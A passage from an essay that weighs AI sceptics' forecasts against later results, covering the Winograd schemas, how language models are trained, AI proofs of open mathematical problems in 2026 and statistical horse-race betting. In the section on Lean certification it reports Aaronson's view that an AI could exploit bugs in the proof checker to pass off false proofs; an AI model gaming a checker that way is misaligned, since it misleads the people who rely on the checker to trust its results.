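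The remaining problems seemed to need common sense. Understanding the trophy sentence requires much the same knowledge as understanding the box in the pen, that a thing must be smaller than its container. Levesque and colleagues thought that a large body of English text "would likely not help much". They called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words "feared" and "advocated" would let a machine switch from one answer to the other.

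| Date | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published stories | 58% |
| May 2019 | 273 Winograd sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | A separate set of Winograd sentences | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The same 273 sentences as in May | 90.1% |

The 2016 score comes from the only contest the organisers held. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that no entrant did well enough for a prize or even a second round. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), reports that most entrants had written down the knowledge that the published examples required, and that their programs did no better than chance on new examples. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus would have predicted this. The systems that succeeded in 2019 were language models trained first on large amounts of text and then on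 sentences similar to those in the challenge.

Several people had warned that a machine might pass the test without common sense. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the test would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. He had once expected, wrongly, that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. The researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student would probably solve the test, and Vid Kocijan, who built the system that scored 72.5%, was a graduate student at the time.

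Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the expanded proposal, conclude that the critics were right and that solving the schemas does not show common sense. They had good evidence. In 2021, other researchers found that scores fell considerably when they tightened the marking and removed accidental clues from the sentences. Many models that chose the right noun could not explain their choice.

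But Hofstadter had predicted tricks that would work only on a narrow problem, and this part of his forecast has not held up. The method that solved the schemas also proved useful for almost everything else people do with text. Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing short questions that have one right answer with tests such as answering open questions about a long document, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots now do both every day, though not always reliably.

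### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Many of these "words" are really fragments of words.) Developers train it on an enormous amount of text by hiding the next word, letting the model predict it, and then adjusting the network's weights so that the real word would have received a higher probability. They repeat this over and over, with the aim of making the following quantity small:

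$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Here *w* with a subscript *t* is the word at position *t*, *T* is the number of words, and *P* is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. If that probability is 0.2, the penalty for the word is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.3 lowers the penalty to about 1.20.

Melanie Mitchell's Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* illustrates next-word prediction with the sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". "Deserved" and "expected" are likely to come next, and "grapes" is not. The example contains a small Winograd schema, because "he" is the student if the next word is "deserved" and the professor if it is "intended". A model that keeps track of who does what in such stories will make better predictions, so training rewards keeping track even without explicit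 instruction about pronouns.

The network represents each word as a long list of numbers. Each of its many layers changes every word's list by mixing in information from other words, in proportions the network has learned. In "The inkstand was in the pen", the numbers for "pen" can shift towards the meaning "enclosure" because of "inkstand", "in" and the word order. The words don't need fixed meanings before this process starts. Each layer refines the results of the one before, much as repeated guesses solved the two equations.

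A language model can be trained without Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, so nobody has to write down that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens. Training on many sentences about what people put into boxes, bags and enclosures changes the model's weights until it predicts such sentences well. A developer can then test the model on the trophy sentence by replacing "it" with each noun in turn and comparing the probabilities of the two sentences.

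A language model also avoids Dreyfus's dilemma about relevance. It runs a calculation of roughly the same size for each word, whatever the subject, instead of searching a list of facts, and it learns what matters as it learns to predict. It sometimes misses the decisive fact, but people do too, as Papert said in 1968.

A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, for instance by having people choose the better of two replies. More recently, they have also rewarded models for answers that a computer can check.

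The basic training task for language models is almost a formal domain. The vocabulary is a fixed list, every prediction has one right answer, and a computer can score it instantly. But doing the task well requires some grasp of matters that nobody can list, because people wrote the text about everything that concerned them. Since a formal exercise can teach a skill that isn't formal, the distinction between formal and open-ended tasks turned out not to separate what machines can learn from what they can't.

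### Was Dreyfus wrong?

In the summary of his 1965 report, Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in non-formal activities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the human brain was the only existing example. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer whose parts "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". Such a computer would naturally work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" rather than perform a sequence of operations on ten-digit numbers.

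Shannon's description fits a language model well. Few of its individual weights have a function anyone can describe, and it represents words with similar uses by similar lists of numbers. A defender of Dreyfus can therefore say that the different sort of computer was built and did what he expected.

The report's wording doesn't support this defence. Dreyfus wrote that machines capable of such tasks "could not be digital computers", and that in the long run researchers should think of "non-digital automata". Language models run on digital computers, which handle vague similarity by multiplying and adding numbers. Shannon had contrasted that kind of operation with vague similarity. Dreyfus's central mistake about language was to assume that a machine made of exact steps could work only with exact meanings.

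Dreyfus was also wrong about learning. He argued that a machine couldn't get around the problem by learning, using an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown", a child with no language can't tell whether the word names the colour, the shape or the table itself. Dreyfus concluded that the learner must already share some of the teacher's goals and interests. A language model shares none of them, and nobody points at anything for it. It can still learn that "brown" is a colour word, because in millions of sentences "brown" occurs where "red" and "green" could, and seldom where "table" could.

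Dreyfus was more accurate about programs made of explicit facts and rules. In 1997 he told a television audience that a rule-using robot would never understand natural language, but he exempted computers that simulate neurons. The hand-written programs in the 2016 contest still scored at about the level of chance. Language models are only loosely similar to brains, but they are much closer to the machines he exempted than to those he ruled out. The limit he described was real for the programs he had studied, but he was wrong to extend it to everything a digital computer could run.

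Unlike Deep Blue's success at chess, AlphaGo's 2016 match was a good reason to become more optimistic about AI's ability to handle language. AlphaGo's networks learned by gradually adjusting their weights, as language models do.

### Meaning from text alone

Newer critics mostly accept that language models write well but deny that this amounts to understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language, that is, the words themselves, cannot learn what those words mean. They treat meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to achieve.

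In Bender and Koller's main thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two people, successfully making small talk with the other. Then the other person writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Because the octopus has never encountered bears or sticks, Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

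The story combines a view about what meaning is with a prediction about behaviour. The prediction looked reasonable in 2020, when language models often answered such messages with nonsense, but chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. This is partly because the internet contains far more about bears and sticks than the messages on one cable would. If people have described enough of the world in enough ways, a system can learn a lot about how things behave from the descriptions.

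Bender and Koller may still be right that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, but if so, a machine can give useful answers without meaning in their sense, so their view implies no limit on performance. Their argument also applies to fewer systems than it did. They accepted that data connecting words to something else could in principle teach meaning, and leading models now learn from images, from people's judgements of their replies and from the results of running code.

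Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, made a similar argument with a more specific example. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so no model trained on text would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer the question the following year, and the models of 2025 and 2026 answer it easily.

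A right answer to this question is now weak evidence, since the interview and many discussions of it are online. The same applies to the question about the trophy and the suitcase. But models also correctly answer new questions of this kind, such as what happens to a full cup when someone tilts the tray beneath it. LeCun was wrong to assume that text contains no evidence of facts too obvious to state, since stories about moving house, waiting tables and earthquakes depend on such facts.

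Later in 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". The Yale Review quotes this with some sympathy. Their claim, like Dreyfus's in 1997, is about the limits of what a particular kind of machine can achieve. It has become hard to test because nobody now trains a leading model on language alone.

### Marcus's wall

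In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that AI needed a different approach. He wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was good at recognising patterns but unreliable when a situation differed from its training examples.

One of his examples came from tests that he and Davis had run on OpenAI's GPT-3. They described a very thirsty person who pours a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, and sniffs it but can't smell anything because of a cold. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead."

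Marcus took this as a failure to reason about everyday things, since grape juice is harmless. That is a fair criticism of a system that people wanted to use for advice. But GPT-3 was predicting text, and a writer who mentions that a drink looks fine and that the character can't smell it is usually preparing the reader for poison. A likely continuation of a story can be very different from good advice, and later training on human preferences reduced that difference.

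Marcus hedged his main forecast, writing that deep learning "may" already be running into scaling limits. He also wrote that making models bigger had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He was wrong about reasoning. By 2025 AI systems were performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have since gone much further. He was closer to right that making a model bigger doesn't automatically make it more trustworthy, which is why developers now put so much work into the stages after basic training.

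Marcus also argued that AI would need to manipulate symbols, as algebra and ordinary software do. His evidence was a 2021 contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time. A program built on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep learning entry by a score of about three to one. He suspected that neural networks lost because they could not memorise a dungeon that kept changing.

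The results on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggest that Marcus was half right. GPT-6 Astra did well on them by turning them into logical rules, so symbols do seem to help with unfamiliar problems. But a neural network produced the symbols, and its designers did not have to build a separate system for them. Models that write and run computer code use symbols in a similar way. If this counts as the "hybrid" Marcus asked for, developers reached it by taking deep learning further in the direction he thought was blocked.

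### Failures unlike human ones

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review makes a criticism that is harder to answer with better scores. She uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that do very well on some problems but fail on others that a person would consider similar. Someone who can solve hard equations can almost certainly do a primary school exercise, but a language model that solves them may still fail the exercise.

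Her clearest example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. A solver that assumes it must use every number will subtract the five and get 185. In results from 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals.

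This is an example of the old problem of relevance. Dreyfus said that machines could not tell the essential from the accidental, and here the models failed to do so in a children's arithmetic problem. The failure is a matter of degree, though, because the same models can summarise documents, which requires ignoring irrelevant details. Schoolchildren also make mistakes on problems that include an unneeded number, since they learn to expect that a teacher included every number for a reason.

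Mitchell also doubts many of the successes. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems or their solutions. A neural network trained to recognise skin cancer was more likely to call a mark malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often measured the dangerous ones. As with the Winograd results of 2019, these scores did not measure what people thought they did.

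It is less clear how far the complaint about generalisation applies to the newest models. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra was learning ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games faster than most human testers, though it scored much lower when it had to rely on its own saved notes. So models' ability to handle unfamiliar tasks has improved very quickly, but it still depends heavily on the setup around them.

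The longest-lasting complaint is that errors can look like good work. Mitchell notes that a system that summarises real books accurately may also produce an equally confident summary of a book that doesn't exist. Bar-Hillel worried about this in 1960, when some groups were willing to accept translations that were smooth but only about "95%" correct. He called this low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise", because readers could not know which sentences to doubt.

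Bar-Hillel had reason to be concerned, because even rare mistakes add up over a long text. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a page of 20 sentences has a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake. At 99.9% per sentence, the chance falls to 2%, which is good enough for most purposes but not for a contract of several hundred pages. Bar-Hillel wanted the machine to print several possible translations wherever its output was uncertain and let a human editor choose. This works only if the machine can detect its own uncertainty, which Mitchell lists among the things today's systems still do badly.

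## Mathematics

A computer can catch mistakes in a mathematical proof if someone writes the proof in a language that a checking program can read, whereas a mistake in a fluent translation can go unnoticed for years. In 2026 AI systems solved a series of famous open problems, many of them with computer-checked proofs. Mathematics is now the example sceptics use most often when they argue that formal domains are special.

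One of these sceptics is the astrophysicist Adam Frank, who wrote *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) three days after OpenAI published several hundred results at once. He called the results impressive but likened mathematics to chess. Both have formal rules, so in his view mathematics "was always going to be susceptible" to machines that are good at applying such rules step by step. He expected the implications for the rest of science to be "limited", because other sciences study a messy physical world.

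Gary Marcus was less sure what to conclude. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or a clever use of a proof checker and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". He thought outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the system worked or how often it failed.

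### Theorems that machines could not find

If mathematics was always going to be susceptible to AI, earlier sceptics could have said so, but Dreyfus said nearly the opposite. His 1965 table put proofs in undecidable mathematics, which includes the arithmetic of whole numbers, in the same column as chess, among the tasks barely open to computers, and listed "intuition and calculation" as the appropriate procedure for them.

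Dreyfus had some evidence for this. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. A later program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without any rules of thumb, but only because a mechanical procedure exists for logic this simple. Herbert Gelernter of IBM then wrote a program that proved theorems of school geometry. In 1960 he claimed that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did so in that time.

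Enthusiasts also overrated the programs' results. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby praised the geometry program for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof was already credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

Simon's forecast that a machine would prove an important theorem by 1967 also failed. On a generous reading, it came true 29 years late, in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s. If that theorem is considered too minor, the forecast did not come true until the 2020s.

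Computers were very good at applying formal rules throughout this period. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians have been developing programs to check proofs for about 50 years. These programs follow rules far more reliably than people do, but they could not find proofs of hard theorems. So Frank's explanation leaves out whatever changed in the 2020s.

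People who worked in the affected fields did not expect it either. *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes a complaint that nobody at a theoretical computer science conference seemed to take seriously the idea that AI would soon do their work. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had ended his keynote there with a joke about it. In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper.

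A year later Aaronson complained of a "shell game", in which people deny that AI will do something and then, once it has, say that nobody ever doubted it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that in 2006 even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Aaronson's recollection is good evidence against the "always going to be" claim. It is weaker evidence that panic is now the right response, because people can be wrong about what a future success would mean, as Hofstadter was about chess.

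### How a machine finds a proof

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, one of the form "A" and one of the form "A implies B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). A computer can check the list line by line. Lean, the most popular proof checker, uses a richer language but works on the same principle.

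A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start from *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*. It must then give a whole number *k* for which *a* + *b* = 2*k*. Lean rejects *k* = *mn* but accepts *k* = *m* + *n*, because 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). Lean can check any proposed *k*, but a person or another program usually has to come up with it. In research, the missing piece may be a lemma (an intermediate result) that nobody has stated before.

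A computer could in principle find any proof that exists by listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one. But if a proof takes 30 steps and there are 100 reasonable things to try at each step, there are 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences, which is too many to check. Dreyfus pointed to the same obstacle in chess.

A language model makes the search manageable by proposing steps that are likely to work, as the policy network did with moves in AlphaGo. If the model picks a right step half the time, one attempt in about a billion gets through all 30 steps, compared with one in 24 if it picks a right step 90% of the time. Real proofs can take more than one route, and a program can back up after a bad step, so these numbers only illustrate how much good guesses help.

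The model first learns to guess from mathematical writing, nearly all of which is informal. Nesterov says he knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article that strictly followed Hilbert's definition. A published proof skips steps, relies on the reader's background knowledge and explains why an approach is promising. Reading such text well takes the kind of skill Dreyfus called non-formal.

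The model then improves through *reinforcement learning*, in which training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Here the reward is *checkable*, meaning that a program can award it automatically. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt scores 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. A common method then changes the model's weights θ in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

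Here *x* is the problem, *yᵢ* is one of the *n* attempts, *rᵢ* is its score, and *r̄* is the average score. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make that attempt more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely, including the choice of a helpful lemma, even though nobody has told the model which choice helped.

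If all 16 attempts fail, every term in the sum is zero and the model learns nothing. The checker cannot identify a failed attempt that was on the right track. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time, and they raise the difficulty as the model improves. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its 2024 system, on millions of problems in Lean.

A proof checker allows unlimited practice with reliable marking in mathematics, as self-play did in Go. But it does not provide an opponent of matching strength, and it does not rank the steps it would accept. The model or people must therefore choose which lemmas and objects to try.

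### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

| Date | Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Human markers |
| May 2026 | Disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years | Mathematicians |
| September 2026 | Infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, given an outside force | Lean |
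| October 2026 | OpenAI's release of 372 results in many fields, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | Lean, for that conjecture and some of the others |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean and several independent checkers |

The Olympiad is a contest for secondary school students, with six problems over two days. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached silver-medal level using formal proofs, but took up to three days on a problem. In 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and wrote their proofs in English. This is some evidence against Marcus's less flattering possibility, because those systems did not need Lean to find or present a proof. Checkable rewards may still have helped train them.

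The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof that such a flow can stop being smooth and reach infinite speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson estimated that the computing cost $15 million or more, and wrote that probably no human had yet read and understood the proof.

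A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, many of them in computer science. One was about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. For two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the usual method takes about *n*³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a faster method, and researchers had since lowered the exponent to about 2.373. OpenAI's system lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, using what Aaronson describes as a completely different approach. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, that cuts the number of steps from about 3 billion to 1 billion, ignoring overheads.

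In November OpenAI proved that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Aaronson (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026) writes that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. He had not expected proving that it was higher to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can find an approximate answer even slightly better than a known method gives. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that several of the 372 results could each have been the result of the year in their area, though almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs.

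The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Written versions of the proof came to more than 250,000 pages.

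Volunteers certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

- The formal statement in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean, correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
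- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own core program and several other checkers, some of them written in different programming languages.

The first item needs human judgement. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but experts had to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians have meant since 1859. The other three items make the domain formal.

The checkers can be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that bugs in Lean have allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. But by his count, no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, while several without one had not held up. An episode from the same day, reported by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, illustrates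 the difference. A mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a proof by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand rather than by AI, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### How much the machines did alone

The most famous result is not the best evidence of what a machine can do by itself, because an expert, Alpöge, worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude also contributed more detail than any person could have written out.

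Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. Everyone agrees that the proof built on an approach pioneered by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Aaronson reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University has published an account of his and Alpöge's part in the work, and that it differs substantially from OpenAI's account. Aaronson does not try to settle the dispute, but writes that OpenAI moved in with far greater resources after hearing of progress on the problem.

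If so, people had already helped choose the problem, since it is much easier to commit $15 million of computing to a problem once competent people seem to be making progress on it. But OpenAI's system still had to turn a promising approach into a complete proof.

OpenAI's October results are better evidence of independence. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's report that most of them came from a single prompt. Frank objects that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of work on them. That is true, but a doctoral student also gets both from a supervisor and still has to find the proof.

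Marcus's question about failures matters more here, because solving 372 problems would show that a system was reliable if it had attempted 500, but not if it had attempted 50,000. Even with the lower success rate, its solutions would still be proofs that experts had failed to find for decades.

AI models seem to rely on persistence as well as insight. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's output on the Erdős problem. He explained that most people who worked on the conjecture shared Erdős's belief that it was true and so tried to prove it, while the model looked for evidence that it was false. Bloom wrote that AI often succeeds by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". The cost of the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that it also took a lot of searching.

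A company with enough computers can explore unpromising paths that a mathematician with good taste wouldn't have time to try. So what looks like a better choice of paths may partly be the ability to try more wrong ones. AlphaZero likewise examined far more positions than a grandmaster does. But more searching can't be the whole explanation, since trying steps without guidance would take 10⁶⁰ attempts even in the small example above.

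The results on the Erdős conjecture and the exponent for multiplying matrices also went against expert opinion. OpenAI's system then answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most people in the field expected. A system that only imitated mathematicians' hunches would have pursued the wrong answers.

### Proof without understanding

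De Toffoli and Duede accept that AI is settling important conjectures but deny that this is what mathematicians want from a proof. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that a person who follows it has a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on trusting anybody. Someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis because several programs had accepted 17 million lines of code would be relying on testimony, even if that testimony is good. De Toffoli and Duede do not claim that human proofs are more reliable, and they admit that these often contain gaps and small mistakes.

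This is a serious argument about the purpose of mathematics, and many mathematicians agree with it. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration, which one of them, Terence Tao, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) adds that usefulness can't be separated from understanding, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask.

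None of this limits what machines can prove, but a related argument by the mathematician David Bessis does concern their abilities. In April, Bessis (2026) wrote in *The fall of the theorem economy* that proving theorems is often not the hard part. He says one of his own best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to state. He calls the system of axioms and deductions "official math" and the human work of intuition "secret math". In his subtitle, he suggests that AI could destroy mathematics "and barely touch it".

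The October results cast some doubt on this division. Dana Moshkovitz, who spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture and is married to Aaronson, read OpenAI's proof the evening it came out. In messages that Aaronson published, she called it "horribly written" and full of irrelevant citations, but said that it depends on a completely new code, a way of encoding information. She called it "some alien craziness" and thought that a more natural proof might exist. So a machine can produce new concepts when a problem requires them, but nobody yet knows whether other people will go on to use them for decades, as they do with the kind Bessis values.

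Moshkovitz's reading also included a small test of whether Astra, OpenAI's public model, understood the proof. The paper never clearly stated what one of its main components achieved, so she asked Astra, which combined statements from throughout the paper into reasonable claims. A reader would ask the same of a colleague who had understood the proof, though Bender and Koller might deny that this is understanding.

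Aaronson added a reply to the critics to *The Mathocalypse* two days later, accepting much of what they value. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do new things, some of them practical. He took this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. He was less sympathetic to a group that had protested, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," and replied that anyone may try to solve open problems.

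The reply rebuts the charge that the results are empty, since a proof nobody understands today can still teach people something later, but it does not show that anyone will do the work of understanding it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the Riemann proof in terms they can explain, and meanwhile the machines will produce more proofs.

Lean's rules determine what counts as a proof, but not which theorems are interesting or when one proof is better than another, so choosing what to work on was never part of the formal domain. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. Students at the California Institute of Technology did something like this after planning a contest for solving open problems with AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*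 reports that after thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the students changed the aim to finding new proofs of old results, such as one whose proof filled more than 250 journal pages in 1963. Software can check whether a new proof is valid, but human judges must decide whether it is more illuminating.

A model might learn to make such judgements from examples, as models have learned many other things. But Frank's premise that mathematics exists "entirely" within formal rules is wrong about how people practise mathematics, and the machines' best results so far are on questions that people had already chosen and stated exactly.

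### What follows for physics

Frank's second claim was that success in mathematics means little for other sciences. OpenAI's October release allows a partial check, because a few of its results bear on physics. One is an "area law" for certain two-dimensional quantum systems. Roughly, when such a system is in its lowest-energy state, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the length of the region's border rather than its area. Aaronson counts this among the main open problems of its field.

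Another is the answer to the 2007 question about quantum computers. Aaronson thinks it could matter for decoding the radiation that black holes should give off, but only if someone finds an efficient way to construct a mathematical object that the proof only shows to exist. Frank could fairly reply that both results are really mathematics, but theoretical physicists spend much of their time on mathematics of this kind, so a machine that is good at it should be of some use to them.

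Theorems like these provide little evidence about the earlier stages of research, in which someone has to choose a worthwhile question, decide which physical effects to include, and state the problem exactly. A physicist who starts with a puzzling measurement has to do all of that first, and may find after a month that a faulty cable caused the result.

Frank's argument about experiments is stronger. He wrote that AI can help design them but can't anticipate what new and clever ones will show. People can't reliably anticipate this either, which is why they run experiments, and an AI would also have to wait for the results. The Navier–Stokes result, for example, proves that speeds can become infinite in a set of equations, but real water consists of molecules, and the equations stop describing it accurately long before speeds become infinite. Finding out what the water does instead still requires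 measuring it or using a different theory.

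## Forecasting and office work

Nobody can work out the result of a horse race or an experiment from a set of rules. In his 1965 report, Dreyfus used betting on races as an example of a non-formal game, though he thought it "much more systematic" than most everyday problems. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, past performance and jockey, but occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight between the jockey and the owner.

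Dreyfus granted that a machine restricted to the usual facts might do "perhaps better than an average handicapper" (someone who estimates horses' chances). But since it couldn't examine every fact that might matter, he expected it to miss a decisive one now and then and do worse than an intelligent person.

### A computer at the races

William Benter, an American gambler, used a computer system to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, and in 1994 he reported significant profits over five years. *Fundamental vs technical in handicapping* (Humbert X., 2025) reproduces the introduction to his report, which distinguishes systems that rely mainly on the public odds from systems designed to predict how well each horse will run. Benter combined the two approaches.

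The bettors set the odds. The track keeps a share of all the money bet on a race and divides the rest among the winners. If a fifth of the money is on one horse, the public is in effect giving that horse a 20% chance.

The other half of the system was a statistical model. It gave a weight to each recorded fact about a horse and its jockey, and a computer fitted the weights to past results. Bolton and Chapman had described an earlier model of this kind, fitted to 200 races, in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*. Benter then merged the model's probability for each horse, *f*, with the public's probability, *π*:

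$$c_i = \frac{f_i^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j f_j^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_j^{\,\beta}}$$

The exponents *α* and *β* also come from past races and set the weight given to each source. Suppose the model gives three horses chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, the public gives them 20%, 40% and 40%, and both exponents are 0.5. The merged chance for the first horse is 29%. If the track keeps a fifth of the money, a winning $1 bet on that horse pays $4, so the bet returns about $1.17 on average. Using the model alone, the program would estimate an average return of $1.60 and bet far too much.

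Using the odds partly solves Dreyfus's problem. A stable hand who knows about the quarrel may bet against the horse and shift the odds slightly, so the program's data reflects the quarrel even though nobody entered it. A defender of Dreyfus could say that the program's sense of relevance came from thousands of people. That is partly true, and the betting teams also paid for human judgement. One employee watched film of past races to find horses that should have won but had run into other horses. But a program that only copied the public would have lost the track's share of every dollar, so the profit had to come from races where the model captured something the public had missed.

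The program could also miss some decisive facts and still make a profit. If its bets earn 10% on average, and a hidden quarrel or allergy then turns one bet in 50 into a certain loss, the average profit falls to about 8%. Dreyfus was right that such a machine would sometimes do worse than a well-informed person, but a gambler needs to be right only slightly more often than the odds imply. Papert had complained in 1968 that Dreyfus kept switching between ordinary and infallible intelligence, and the racetrack is a good example of the difference.

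Betting on horses is non-formal in Dreyfus's sense, because nobody can list everything that might matter. But a definite winner in each race and a long record of past races were enough for a statistical program.

### Predicting world events

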